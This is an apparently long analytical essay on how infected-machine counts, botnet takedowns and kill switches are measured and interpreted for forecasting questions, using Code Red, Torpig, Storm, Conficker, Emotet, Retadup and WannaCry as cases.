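Any of these questions would have been much harder to settle at the time. In late 2010, a judge would have had Symantec's count and its analysis of the code, but no usable infection logs. The officials' story appeared in 2012, Langner's rebuttal in 2013 and Kaspersky's list of first victims in 2014. A question that closed at the end of 2010 could sensibly have been about how many computers Stuxnet had infected, but not about why it had spread to them.

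## Counting infected machines

While an outbreak is still going on, a count of infected machines may be the only evidence about it that outsiders can check. Researchers have found four main ways to do better than the guess behind the Morris worm's 6,000 machines, and each of them misses some machines:

- Network telescopes record machines that scan at random, but only while they are scanning.
- Sinkholes record machines that try to contact their controllers and can get online.
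- Researchers who join or seize a botnet's own channels can observe the bots that use them.
- Antivirus software reports the malware it finds on the computers where somebody has installed it.

The first two methods usually count internet addresses, which people then often report as machines.

### What a telescope can detect

Suppose that an infected machine picks addresses at random, and that a telescope covers a fraction *p* of all addresses. Each probe, or attempt to contact an address, misses the telescope with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* probes all miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the telescope records at least one of them with probability

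1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the San Diego telescope, *p* is 1/256, so a 95% chance of detection requires *n* to be ln 0.05 / ln(255/256), or about 766 probes. A machine sending ten probes a second, roughly Code Red's pace, sends that many in 77 seconds.

Smaller telescopes take much longer. *Network Telescopes* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2004) gives calculated times for several sizes, again at ten probes a second.

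| Share of IPv4 addresses covered | Average time to the first recorded probe | Time for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 256 | 26 seconds | 77 seconds |
| 1 in 65,536 | 1.8 hours | 5.5 hours |
| 1 in 16.8 million (a block of 256 addresses) | 19 days | 58 days |
| A single address | Over 13 years | Over 40 years |

A small network telescope will undercount a fast outbreak. One covering 1 in 65,536 addresses would record less than 43% of the machines infected with Code Red in any given hour.

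Researchers can multiply the probes they record by 256 to estimate how many the worm is sending altogether. This total doesn't show how many machines are infected, because 10,000 machines sending 100 probes a second produce the same total as 100,000 machines sending ten. Researchers have to count the different addresses that the probes come from to tell these cases apart.

### The Code Red count

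The usual figure of about 360,000 machines infected by Code Red matches a count from CAIDA, a research centre in San Diego. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002) combined records from a large network telescope and two smaller networks, and found just over 359,000 infected addresses on 19 July 2001.

The researchers counted an address only if it had probed at least two different unused addresses. Attackers sometimes flood a target with traffic that carries random forged sender addresses, and a forged address is unlikely to turn up twice. The stricter rule delayed detection only slightly. By the same calculation as before, a machine sending ten probes a second has a 95% chance of hitting the large telescope twice within about two minutes.

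The data had gaps, though. At 16:30 UTC, a filter on a campus router, meant to relieve congestion from the worm, cut off the main monitor. The researchers then had to rely on sampled records from the router. Those records stopped for half an hour, and when they resumed, 7,700 machines seemed to appear all at once. The rate of new infections had reached 2,000 a minute when the main monitor was cut off, and nobody knows how long it stayed that high.

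Researchers using a network telescope can't distinguish a machine that someone has cleaned from one that has merely stopped scanning. Most machines infected with Code Red stopped scanning shortly before midnight on 19 July, although nobody had cleaned them. The worm's author had programmed it to stop spreading on the 20th of the month and attack the White House website instead. It started spreading again on 1 August, and by midnight Moore and colleagues had recorded about 275,000 addresses.

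The count also varied with the time of day, rising around 8 a.m. local time and falling in the afternoon and evening. The researchers suspected that many of the machines were office computers whose users didn't know they were running a web server.

Code Red II, an unrelated worm that appeared that August, was harder to detect because it sent only one probe in eight to a completely random address and the rest to addresses similar to the infected machine's own. At ten probes a second, an infected machine would need about ten minutes for a 95% chance of hitting the telescope, compared with 77 seconds if every probe were random. The researchers saw no change in traffic when Code Red II arrived, and they couldn't tell its probes from Code Red's without recording the contents.

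Bugs in a worm can also distort a network telescope's count. Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran report in *A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points* that a bug made Conficker scan fewer than a quarter of all addresses. A small telescope among the addresses it skipped would have recorded none of its scanning.

### Why addresses are not machines

Between 2 and 16 August 2001, two million IP addresses sent out Code Red, but no more than 143,000 were active in any ten-minute period.

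Possibly two million machines had the worm and most were off at any moment, or possibly the same machines kept changing address. Many internet providers assign customers temporary addresses, so one infected machine can appear under many addresses. To test this, Moore and colleagues counted the addresses in each small block that had sent out the worm over the two weeks, and compared that with the number that had done so in the busiest two hours. In many blocks, the two-week count was up to 15 times the two-hour count. They concluded that counting addresses does not accurately measure a worm's spread over periods longer than a day.

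Shared addresses cause the opposite error, an undercount. The computers in a home or office often connect through one device and appear to the rest of the internet as a single address. If the worm infects 30 of them, a telescope or sinkhole may count only one.

To measure these errors, researchers need malware that identifies each machine, such as Torpig, a botnet that stole bank details and passwords. Its bots used the date to calculate which domain names to contact, and its operators hadn't registered all of the names in advance. In *Your Botnet is My Botnet*, Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues (2009) describe buying the names for three coming weeks and setting up a server that gave the bots valid replies. They controlled the botnet for ten days, until its operators changed the calculation.

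Each bot contacted the server every 20 minutes and sent an identifier, which it normally derived from the model and serial number of the hard disk. The researchers recorded 180,835 identifiers. In 2,079 cases, one identifier came with conflicting details, such as two versions of Windows, which suggested that different machines were sharing it. Counting these machines separately raised the total to 182,914. The researchers then subtracted 114 visitors, some of them apparently fellow researchers, which left 182,800 infected machines.

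Over the same ten days, 1,247,642 addresses contacted the server, or almost seven for every machine. One machine used 694.

The error varied widely between countries:

- Germany had 13.4 addresses per infected machine.
- Italy had 8.2.
- The United States had 2.9.
- The Netherlands had 1.7.

Torpig had more than twice as many infections in Italy as in the United States when counted by IP address, but the United States had the most infected machines. A forecasting question about which country Torpig had hit hardest would have resolved incorrectly if it had used the address data.

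Address sharing was common too. About 79% of the machines were behind a shared connection, a firewall or something similar. In one group that Stone-Gross and colleagues could check, 9,336 machines used 2,753 addresses. One of the two errors raises the count and the other lowers it, but they don't necessarily cancel out, and researchers can't safely use a ratio from one botnet to correct the count for another.

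Counting addresses over a shorter period gives a much better estimate of the number of machines. In a typical hour, Torpig's addresses outnumbered its machines by only about 1%, because few machines changed address that quickly. Over a day, the two counts differed by 36.5%. The researchers also found that the average number of addresses in a day, about 180,000, was close to the number of machines over all ten days. This looks like a coincidence, since the daily address count exceeded the number of machines seen that day by about as much as the ten-day machine total did.

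### What the size of a botnet means

Even with a perfect count, Torpig's size depends on which machines are included. In *My Botnet is Bigger than Yours*, Rajab, Zarfoss and colleagues (2007) distinguish a botnet's footprint, the total number of machines that have belonged to it, from its live population, the number connected to its command channel at the same time. Torpig's footprint over the ten days was 182,800 machines, but its average live population was about 49,000.

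The gap was much wider for some of the botnets that Rajab and colleagues tracked. These botnets took their orders through chat servers, where outsiders could join the channel and watch. The researchers found that some had infected more than 100,000 machines in total, but normally had only a few thousand connected at once. Bots came and went, and the servers could handle only so many at a time.

The live population indicates how large an attack the operator could launch at that moment. The footprint indicates how far the malware has spread, but it never falls, because it includes machines that people have already cleaned. It also depends on how long the count lasts. About 49,000 of Torpig's machines became infected during the ten-day takeover, so a shorter takeover would have produced a smaller footprint.

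Identifiers don't always improve a count. The largest footprints among the chat-based botnets were more than 450,000 when counted by user name but around 100,000 when counted by address. Torpig's identifiers worked well because they came from the hardware and seldom changed.

### How researchers polluted the Storm count

Storm was a peer-to-peer botnet, so researchers could count it by crawling, which means querying each bot for the addresses of others and then querying those in turn. Kanich, Levchenko and colleagues built a crawler and tracked the botnet from June 2007, as they describe in *The Heisenbot Uncertainty Problem*. On a typical day, simply counting identifiers would have given over 900,000 bots, and counting addresses over 300,000, but they thought the true number was probably below 40,000.

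Some of the excess came from ordinary file-sharing software, which used the same network as Storm until October 2007. In one day's sample, only 35% of the participants had Storm. Other identifiers came from people who were studying or attacking the botnet. On 4 April 2008, the researchers listed seven other parties on the network. One in Germany was flooding it with thousands of fake addresses, while one in France seemed only to be taking samples. The researchers' own crawler chose a new random identifier for every message, so over time anyone counting identifiers would have counted it as millions of bots.

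A mistake in Storm's code made the fakes easier to spot. The code could generate only 32,767 different identifiers, so the great majority of the 900,000 couldn't have come from real bots. The same mistake meant that real bots often shared an identifier, so researchers couldn't count bots by counting identifiers.

Kanich and colleagues therefore counted a bot as active only if it replied correctly to several kinds of message. This excluded most of the fakes but also missed real bots on shared connections, which outsiders often can't contact directly. In January 2008, they found ways to get more of these bots to contact the crawler. They counted 22,833 active bots the day before the change and 37,472 the day after. The botnet is very unlikely to have grown by 64% in two days, but someone who saw only the published totals could easily have mistaken the improved count for a new wave of infections.

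This kind of pollution is hard to rule out for any botnet that outsiders can join. The researchers ask anyone who publishes a count to state and test its assumptions, such as whether each bot keeps one identifier and whether two bots can share the same one. They admit that a careful enough imitation of a bot would fool them.

### What antivirus reports add

Antivirus software runs on the infected computer itself, so it can find malware that never scans and never contacts a sinkhole. But antivirus companies only get data from their own customers, who may be better protected than everyone else.

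Counting detections is also not the same as counting bots. If antivirus software removes a worm as soon as it arrives, the software's maker records an infection, but the botnet gains no machine. Ollmann argues in *Size matters* that estimates based on such infection data fail to establish a botnet's true size. The argument holds even though Ollmann worked for Damballa, which specialised in detecting botnets and so had a rival method to promote.

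These reports are better at showing trends. Bitdefender's *How big is the so called Downadup pandemic after all* reports that new Conficker infections grew by 483% in Indonesia and 214% in China from the first half of January 2009 to the second. These percentages show where the worm was speeding up, but nobody can work out a worldwide total from them. Low numbers would have been weak evidence of few infections, since Porras and colleagues found that antivirus tools were consistently poor at detecting Conficker.

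### Conficker's head counts in 2009

Conficker sent no identifier, so researchers had to count infected machines another way. Like Torpig, it calculated new domain names every day. The security company F-Secure registered some of the 250 names that one version would try and logged the machines that made contact. On 16 January 2009, they connected from more than 350,000 IP addresses.

F-Secure estimated that over 8.9 million machines had Conficker, also called Downadup, up from 2.4 million four days earlier. Toni (2009) explains the method in *Calculating the Size of the Downadup Outbreak*, a post on the company's blog. Each copy of the worm counted the computers it had infected through the Windows flaw and included that count in its requests to the domains. One machine in the log had infected 116 others. For each combination of address and browser description, F-Secure took the highest count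 it had seen, then added these counts together.

Readers of the blog were sceptical. One mocked the precision of the figure 8,976,038. Another suggested that the worm's author might have rigged the counter to impress spammers who wanted to rent the botnet. Toni called the figures "very conservative", because the counter left out machines infected through USB sticks or shared folders.

That omission does make the total too low. So does the way the method handled offices, where many machines had the same browser description and shared an address, so that only the highest counter among them survived. But other errors make it too high:

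- A laptop with a counter of 50 that connected from four addresses would add 200 to the total.
- A computer that caught the worm again after a clean-up would count twice.
- A computer that somebody had cleaned for good would still be in the total.

The last of these matters most for how people used the number, because F-Secure presented it as a count of machines infected "right now", but the counters recorded past infections.

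The period the counters covered is also uncertain. Toni writes that they reset whenever a machine restarted, but Porras and colleagues found that the worm saved the value and resumed from it. Both may be right, because they may have examined different versions. The request F-Secure published lacks an ending that version A used and version B dropped, so it may have come from version B, whereas Porras and colleagues mention the saved value specifically for version A.

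A rough check also suggests that 8.9 million may be too high. If all those machines had been behind the 350,000 addresses, each address would have had about 25 machines on average. The Torpig machines that visibly shared addresses averaged between three and four per address. The comparison can't refute the figure, because many of Conficker's machines were probably off that day or unable to reach F-Secure's domains.

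Porras and colleagues at the research institute SRI counted addresses instead. By late January, they had recorded 4.7 million for version A and 6.7 million for version B since the outbreak began. In early February, fewer than one million of the version A addresses and fewer than three million of the version B addresses were active. They judged that the numbers in the press were most likely too high.

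Later estimates still varied widely. eWeek's *Botnet Sizes Exaggerated to Gain More Funding for Defenses* covers a 2011 study by ENISA, the European Union's network security agency, which found that the most common estimates for Conficker were between seven and nine million infected machines. Rapid7's figure is higher, at up to 15 million.

| Published figure | What it counts | Period | Who published it |
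|---|---|---|---|
| Over 350,000 | Addresses that contacted F-Secure's sinkhole | One day, 16 January 2009 | Toni |
| Over 8.9 million | Infections, from the worm's own counters | Cumulative, to 16 January 2009 | Toni |
| 4.7 million (A) and 6.7 million (B) | Addresses | Cumulative, to late January 2009 | Porras and colleagues |
| Under 1 million (A) and under 3 million (B) | Active addresses | Early February 2009 | Porras and colleagues |
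| Up to 15 million | Computers | Peak in 2009 | Rapid7 |

Most of these figures could be accurate at the same time because they measure different things, but none is a direct count of infected machines. The SRI figure of fewer than four million active addresses for the two versions combined comes closest to the number of machines infected at any one time, though shared addresses may hide many more.

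New versions complicated the counting further. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history of the defenders' campaign, reports that the worm's author moved nearly a million machines from the early versions to version C. Version C used a different list of domains, so researchers whose sinkholes covered only the old ones could have mistaken these upgrades for clean-ups.

### What a count has to state

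Rajab and colleagues conclude that a botnet's size is relevant "only within the context of the counting method". A resolution rule with a threshold therefore has to specify the counting method as well as the number.

A threshold for the size of an infection should specify whether it counts machines or IP addresses. Machines are the better choice if the malware sends a reliable identifier, as Torpig did. Otherwise, it is more honest to count addresses over a day or less, preferably over an hour if the malware makes contact that often.

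The rule should also specify whether the count is for one moment or cumulative. Cumulative totals never fall, so they can't be used to tell whether an outbreak is over. Totals for one moment vary with the hour and day of the week, so an average or a daily peak is safer than a single reading.

Researchers must also decide whether to count dormant machines. Storm's creators began encrypting its messages in October 2007, and machines with the old version could no longer communicate with those running the new one. Months later, nearly 5,000 machines were still running the old version at any one time. Including them is right for a count of machines that still have Storm, but it would overstate how many its operators could use to send spam.

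Finally, the rule should specify who does the measuring, because two competent teams can get different counts for the same day. Network Computing's *Flashback Shows Need For Better Botnet Measurements* describes a botnet of Apple computers for which counts on one day ranged from just over half a million to a million. Later, one security company reported a fall to tens of thousands while another still found 700,000. The ENISA study also warned that people have strong incentives to exaggerate botnet sizes, and a security company gets more attention for reporting nine million infections than 350,000 addresses.

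The question "Did Conficker infect more than five million computers by the end of January 2009?" would have had no clear answer. F-Secure's total supports a yes, while SRI's count of active addresses, taken days later, points towards a no. A better question would have been "Will SRI record more than three million different addresses contacting Conficker's domains on any one day before 1 March 2009?" SRI could have answered that from its own logs, even though nobody knew how many computers had the worm.

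## Testing whether a botnet survives attempts to remove it: Conficker

A judge may need to know how many machines are infected, whether the worm's author can still command them, and whether anyone will ever clean them. Conficker is a good case for studying the last two questions because defenders set out to cut off its author in early 2009 and kept records for years afterwards. The author soon stopped sending orders, but the worm kept spreading, and nearly a million machines still had it in 2014.

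### How the worm found its controllers

Conficker appeared in November 2008, four weeks after Microsoft released a patch for the Windows flaw it used. One security company estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009.

Much as Torpig did, Conficker used a formula to turn each day's date into a list of domain names to contact, rather than relying on one fixed command-and-control server. Conficker's author could run the formula too, and could reach the infected machines by registering just one of those names in advance and putting a server there.

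Versions A and B each generated 250 domain names a day. Version A used five endings, such as .com and .org, and tried its list every three hours, while version B used eight and tried its list every two hours. Researchers soon worked out the formulas and could list the names in advance.

Defenders who owned one of Conficker's domain names could count the machines that contacted it, but they couldn't order the worm to delete itself. Conficker would run a file only if it carried a valid digital signature, which required a secret key that presumably only the worm's author had.

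Version C appeared in early March 2009 and was a much larger change. *Conficker C Analysis* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009) estimates that it kept as little as 15% of version B's code. From 1 April, it would generate 50,000 domain names a day with 116 endings, spread over 110 top-level domains, most of them belonging to individual countries. Each machine would pick 500 of the names at random and try each once. Version C also had a peer-to-peer system for passing on signed files.

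### What one missed name was worth

Machines infected with version A or B tried all 250 names on their list, so the author could use a single name to reach nearly all of those online that day. Defenders therefore had to secure the whole list every day.

A machine with version C tried only 500 names out of 50,000, so one name would reach about 1% of the machines in a day. If the author registered one new name every day, the share reached at least once after *d* days would be

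1 − 0.99ᵈ

If 1% of infected machines are reached each day, 26% will have been reached at least once after 30 days. Symantec's *W32.Downadup.C Pseudo-Random Domain Name Generation* (2009) gives a third, which is too high. Even adding 1% for each day gives only 30%, and that counts some machines more than once.

With the longer list, each name could reach only about a hundredth as many machines, but blocking every name became much harder. If defenders secured 99.9% of version C's names, 50 would still be free every day, and an author who registered them all would reach about 40% of the machines within a day. These figures assume that every machine is online and finishes its list, so the real shares would be lower.

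Symantec suggests that the author may have limited each machine to 500 names because more than three million machines might otherwise have contacted the server and overloaded it. Even with this limit, the 1% of machines that received a file could pass it to the others through the peer-to-peer system.

### How defenders blocked the names

At first, a security company called Support Intelligence was registering 500 domain names a day at its own expense. On 28 January 2009, it asked for help from ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) gives ICANN's chronology of what followed.

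The defenders had in mind a recent failure against Srizbi, a large spam botnet. In late 2008, the security company FireEye registered domain names in advance to keep Srizbi's authors from regaining control of it. After about two weeks, FireEye could no longer afford the registrations, and the authors took the botnet back.

On 3 February, ICANN, Microsoft, the FBI and several security researchers met in Atlanta with the companies that ran the .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz registries. A registry is the master list of names under one ending, so its operator can block a name without anyone having to buy it. The operators agreed to block Conficker's names, and ICANN waived its fees. China's registry joined soon after.

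The Conficker Working Group announced itself on 12 February, and Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest and conviction of the worm's author. By then, the group had secured every domain name the worm would generate over the next ten days.

Version C forced the group to expand from eight domain endings to more than a hundred in less than three weeks. ICANN sent each national registry a list of the names to block. Some of the registries' contact details were wrong, and one registry accused ICANN of threatening it. Most cooperated, but some refused to block names without a court order. Piscitello points out that even a one-day delay could hamper the response, because the worm generated a new list every day.

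The formula also sometimes produced domain names that already belonged to someone. One of the names for 13 March belonged to Southwest Airlines, whose website might have slowed or failed when millions of infected machines contacted it. The airline pointed the name at one of the group's sinkholes instead.

### Where the blocking failed

Machines with version B began upgrading to version C on about 5 March. The group then failed to secure domain names on 10 and 17 March, mostly because of human error, and more machines upgraded. The Rendon Group gives the number of missed names as two in one place and three in another. The upgrade on 5 March may explain the difference. Altogether, nearly a million machines upgraded to version C.

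No disaster happened on 1 April, when version C was due to start using its longer list of domain names, although journalists had expected one. A week later, the author used the peer-to-peer system to send a new version, E, to machines with version C. Blocking domain names couldn't stop this update because it didn't use them.

Version E installed a spam-sending program and a fake antivirus program that tricked people into paying for it. On 3 May, version E deleted itself and left version C in place. The Rendon Group thinks the author had probably rented the botnet to another criminal group.

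Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) report in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* that close to a million people bought the fake program. Conficker can't have led to all of those sales. The defenders saw just over a million addresses with version C that April, so nearly every victim would have had to pay. The sellers must have reached most of their customers in other ways.

The author's last known act was to release version E. By the time the Rendon Group finished its report in June 2010, nobody had seen another version or any new orders.

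### What the group thought it had achieved

The Rendon Group interviewed 15 members of the working group. All but one considered the effort at least a qualified success at slowing the worm and preventing a major attack. They were much more critical of the effort to clean infected machines, which some called an "absolute failure" or "complete failure". Nobody had identified the worm's author either, though members thought this was a job for the police.

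Members also reviewed a draft of the report, so it is largely the group's assessment of itself. That makes the admission about cleaning infected computers more convincing than the claim about preventing an attack, which also depends on what Conficker's author intended to do.

Conficker's author probably meant to use it, although some researchers suggested that it might have been only a distraction from more profitable malware, such as Torpig, or a test of how defenders would react. The author released five versions in under five months and kept up with research in cryptography. Version B used an algorithm its inventors had published only weeks earlier, and version C included their correction of a flaw in it. The author also let somebody use the botnet at least once, which would be surprising if Conficker were only a distraction.

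But blocked domain names can't fully explain why the author stopped. In December 2009, 300,000 to 400,000 addresses still had version C, which included a peer-to-peer system, but the author sent them nothing. The Rendon Group observes that the author "did not seem to have tried his or her hardest", and suggests that the attention may have deterred the author. In April 2010, Mikko Hypponen of F-Secure called Conficker a "headless botnet" (Prince, 2010, *Conficker*).

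It would therefore be very hard to settle whether the working group *prevented* an attack, but much easier to settle whether the author delivered any new code after a certain date.

### How slowly the infection declined

Asghari and colleagues tracked Conficker in 62 countries using the working group's sinkhole records from February 2009 to September 2014. They counted the IP addresses seen in an average hour to limit double counting.

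Infections peaked around the end of 2010, nearly two years after the blocking began, since the worm didn't need orders to spread. After the peak, the number of infections in each country fell by a roughly constant percentage, following the curve

N(t) = H·e^(−γt)

where *H* is the number at the peak, *t* is the number of weeks since then and *γ* is the weekly rate of decline. The median country had a *γ* of 0.009, which means that infections fell by 37% a year. The slowest declines were about 23% a year and the fastest over 50%.

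At the median rate, infections halve in about a year and a half. They take nearly five years to fall to a tenth of their peak and nearly ten to fall to a hundredth.

Several countries had set up national centres to speed this up by collecting reports of infected machines, passing them to internet providers and helping customers clean their computers. Asghari and colleagues found that the centres had no visible effect on how fast Conficker grew, how high it peaked or how quickly it declined. When they compared the rates of decline in countries with and without a centre, the *p*-value was 0.54, so a difference at least that large would arise by chance about half the time.

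Only a few countries had centres, so the test could have missed a small benefit. Staff at the German centre also said that much of Germany's response to Conficker had happened before the centre opened in 2010. Even so, a large effect should have been visible.

Internet providers may have ignored the reports because Conficker no longer seemed dangerous. That would have been a mistake, because when the researchers compared Conficker's records with those of GameOver Zeus, a newer botnet, they found that 15% of the addresses with GameOver Zeus also had Conficker. Two North American providers that warned customers said some repeatedly ignored the warnings and others soon caught the worm again.

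The worm's design made it hard to remove. It turned off Windows updates and antivirus programs, and from version B on it could reinfect a cleaned computer from a USB stick used to back up files before the cleaning. Version C also disabled Windows' safe mode and deleted the restore points that would have let users undo the infection.

Unlicensed software was a better predictor of infections than the presence of a national centre. Together with a country's level of technological development, it accounted for 78% of the variation in peak infection levels, after allowing for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. People with unlicensed copies often turned off automatic updates because they feared an update would disable their software. In many countries, Conficker declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, so the owners of infected machines were probably slower than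 average to replace them.

### The most recent counts

Other published figures fit the curve fairly well. SecurityWeek reported in 2011 that at least four million addresses a day were trying to contact Conficker's update servers. In about 2015, DomainTools put the number of infected addresses at over 700,000. If the two figures are comparable, the number fell by roughly 35% a year.

The latest available figure, from about 2020, counts detections rather than infected machines. *After 12 Years, Malware's puzzling Nuisance Worm Conficker Refuses To Die* reports that Bitdefender was recording up to 150,000 detections a month. One infected machine can attack many others, so this could represent far fewer than 150,000 infected machines.

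Recent counts are scarce partly because people stop monitoring a worm once it seems unimportant. Jisc, which runs the British universities' network, switched off its own Conficker monitoring in February 2014. It said that a handful of alerts a day no longer justified the effort, though it would still pass on reports from others (Jisc, 2014). If a forecasting question depends on one organisation's data, that organisation could easily stop collecting it before the question is resolved.

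Sinkholes also miss machines that never go online, including many in factories and power plants. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) examines a Conficker infection at the Gundremmingen nuclear plant in Germany in 2016. Carhart and Hoff (2026) write in *Practical Considerations for Legacy Commodity Malware Cleanup in OT* that industrial companies installing detection tools for the first time are finding malware that has been there for years, sometimes decades.

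*We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (Carhart, 2026) reports that it's not uncommon to find between 10 and 70 different worms at one site. The infected computers are often too old for modern security software and too important to switch off. Nobody can say how many of them have Conficker, but it clearly hasn't disappeared completely.

### Botnets that came back

Emotet's history was almost the opposite of Conficker's. Its operators used email to infect computers and then charged other criminals to install malware on them. In January 2021, police from several countries seized its servers, and that April they used Emotet's own update system to remove it from most of the infected machines.

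In November 2021, computers infected with TrickBot, a separate botnet, began installing a new version of Emotet. Whoever rebuilt Emotet didn't need the old bots, because they had the code and access to machines that other criminals had already infected. Conficker's author left behind millions of infected machines and never publicly returned to them. The number of machines left after a takedown was a poor guide to whether the botnet would come back.

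Retadup, a worm that spreads on USB sticks, took much longer to return. Police seized its servers in 2019, and Antipov's *850 тысяч компьютеров очистили, ботнет уничтожили* (2026) puts the number of computers cleaned at 850,000. In November 2026, Kaspersky's *The Retadup USB worm is back to spread CoffeeLoader* (2026) reported that it was spreading other malware again. According to The Hacker News' *Retadup Worm Resurfaces 7 Years After Takedown to Spread CoffeeLoader Malware* (2026), somebody had revived its servers.

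### Tests for cut-off, clean-up and revival

A botnet could be said to have survived if its operator can still reach the bots, if the machines are still infected, or if somebody has rebuilt it. Each of these needs its own test and waiting period. The waiting periods and the 90% threshold below are suggestions based on these cases.

| Test | What to look for | Waiting period | Conficker | Emotet |
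|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | The operator sends no new code or orders to the existing bots | 90 days since the last delivery | Passed in July 2009 | Passed in April 2021 |
| Clean-up | Infections are at least 90% below their peak | One year, then yearly checks | Failed for years; median country due to pass in about 2015 | Probably passed after the removal in April 2021 |
| Revival | Someone releases a new version or restores working controllers | At least one year after the cut-off | None known | Revived in November 2021 |

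A 90-day wait would have been long enough to catch the known failures. Srizbi's creators regained control after about two weeks. Conficker's creator got new code to the bots about three weeks after the working group announced itself, and again about eight weeks after. The 90 days should start again after each delivery of new code, but not after version E's deletion on 3 May, which the creator had already programmed in April.

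Sinkhole data alone isn't enough for the cut-off test, because orders may arrive through a peer-to-peer system. Researchers should also watch machines that they have deliberately left infected. The working group discovered version C this way, when one member's machine received the upgrade. Even 90 days without orders would show only that the operator sent nothing those machines could receive, not that the operator had lost the ability to send anything.

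A month is too short for the clean-up test. At the median rate, Conficker infections fell by only about 4% a month, and a fault in the sinkhole could easily hide or exaggerate a change that small. Asghari and colleagues found gaps in their data that lasted from a few hours to several weeks and looked like sudden drops in infections. A rule should compare the average hourly count over a whole month with that of the same month a year earlier, excluding periods when the sinkhole was down. It should also be explicitly limited to machines that can reach the sinkhole.

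The test for a revival should require a new version or working controllers, not just new infections. Conficker's author had gone quiet by May 2009, but the worm was still infecting an estimated 50,000 machines a day, including some it had infected before.

Emotet returned in less than ten months and Retadup in seven years, so someone who waited one year would have seen only Emotet's return. Since no waiting period can rule out a later revival, forecasters should ask whether a botnet will return by a particular date rather than whether it has gone for good.

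## Interpreting a kill switch or a shutdown by outsiders

Only Conficker's author could have ordered it to delete itself. Other worms have stopped because someone, not always the author, sent a message or registered a domain name. Such a shutdown could mean that the author had lost control and others had to step in, or that the program was controllable all along.

### The stop message in the Xerox PARC worm

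*The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes an experiment at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), which had over 100 Alto computers on one network. Many were idle at night, and Shoch and Hupp wanted to use them. Their worm ran in several pieces, called segments, each on a different machine. When one segment stopped reporting, the others looked for an idle machine and copied the program to it.

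The worm couldn't break into a computer. It checked whether each machine was free, and an idle one would accept a request to restart and load the worm. Shoch and Hupp also left out any code for writing to local disks, so that their colleagues would trust the program.

One night, Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines. The next morning, dozens of computers had crashed. When someone restarted a machine, the worm soon took it over and it crashed again. Shoch and Hupp suspected that a copy had become corrupted between machines, so that every new segment failed on arrival and the surviving segments kept searching for replacements. They couldn't tell which machines the surviving segments were on, and some of the computers were in locked rooms.

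The researchers had worried about something like this and had built in an emergency stop. They used a separate control program to send a message over the network that stopped every running worm. But 100 machines around the building remained crashed, and nobody could restart them over the network.

Shoch and Hupp had failed to confine the worm, which had taken many more machines than they intended, but they could still stop it. They were fortunate that the fault prevented new segments from starting but left the old ones able to receive the shutdown message. If the corruption had disabled the code that listened for that message, they would probably have had to search the building for machines running the worm.

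They later wrote a "worm watcher", a program that monitored the network and could shrink a worm or shut it down if it grew too large. They also found more ordinary causes of runaway growth. If a fault split the network between the two segments of a worm, each would stop detecting the other and start a replacement, leaving two worms when the connection was restored.

### How a stranger stopped WannaCry

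WannaCry was ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to restore them. It began spreading at about 8 a.m. UTC on 12 May 2017. Each new copy first tried to connect to a web address made of random-looking letters. It quit if the connection succeeded; otherwise it installed itself, encrypted files and attacked other machines. Nobody had registered the domain, so at first the connection always failed.

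Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher at Kryptos Logic who blogs as MalwareTech, describes in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) how he ran a sample of the worm, saw it contact the unregistered domain and registered it. He had registered several thousand such domains in the previous year to build sinkholes, and he expected only to track the infections. Halstead and Righetti put the registration about seven hours into the attack.

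At first, nobody understood what Hutchins had done by registering the domain. An analyst at the security group Talos asked for his sample of the worm and couldn't get it to do anything. That evening, Hutchins asked an employee to read the code, and the employee told him that the registration had triggered the encryption. Meanwhile, a researcher at another company had posted that the registration had stopped the worm.

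Hutchins ran the worm on a test machine that could reach the domain, and nothing happened. He then blocked that machine's access to the domain and ran the worm again, and it encrypted the files. Only access to the domain differed between the two runs, so this is very good evidence that the domain worked as a kill switch.

### Why WannaCry still hit some machines

Registering the domain did not help people whose files WannaCry had already encrypted, and it protected only machines that could reach the domain. Computers with no internet connection were therefore unprotected. Many office computers reach the web through an intermediary server called a proxy. Stevens (2017) noticed that the worm ignored proxy settings and tried to connect directly, so it could fail to reach the domain and keep running even on a computer whose user could browse normally.

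Some firewall operators and internet providers may also have blocked the domain because it looked malicious, according to Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry: Two Weeks and 16 Million Averted Ransoms Later* (2017). If so, they unwittingly removed the protection for their users.

WannaCry's kill switch worked only while its domain stayed online. Attackers flooded Kryptos Logic's servers several times, starting with a Mirai botnet. The servers stayed up, but if they had gone down, new copies of WannaCry would have started encrypting files again. Nearly a year later, Kryptos Logic (2018) was still warning that a restart or a changed firewall rule could let the worm break out inside the networks of companies that relied on their own proxies or name servers to block it.

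Hutchins warned on the day after the attack that anyone could remove the check and release the worm again. Somebody then released an edited version, but it kept the check and only changed the domain. Suiche registered the new domain on 14 May (Suiche, 2017). Kryptos Logic saw very little spread from the copycat versions.

### What the check was for

NVISO, where Stevens worked, thought the domain was most likely a kill switch that the attackers had built in but never registered. Hutchins thought it was a badly designed defence against analysis. Researchers often run malware in a sandbox, an isolated test system, and some sandboxes answer every web request, even for domains that don't exist. Malware can check for this by contacting a domain that its author knows is unregistered. If it gets an answer, it is probably in a sandbox and can quit before researchers learn much.

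Another piece of malware, Necurs, used a version of this trick. It contacted five random domains and quit if all of them led to the same address. WannaCry always used the same domain, so once Hutchins had registered the domain, every new copy that could reach it behaved as if in a sandbox. An analyst at the antivirus company Bitdefender gave SecurityWeek the same explanation.

The sandbox explanation seems more likely, mainly because a kill switch that any stranger can trigger is a poor one. But an author who wanted to stop the worm later would also need a fixed domain, and Halstead and Righetti consider the purpose unclear. They mention that the worm's authors may have wanted more control over its spread, and cite Hutchins's later suggestion that it may have got out slightly earlier than intended.

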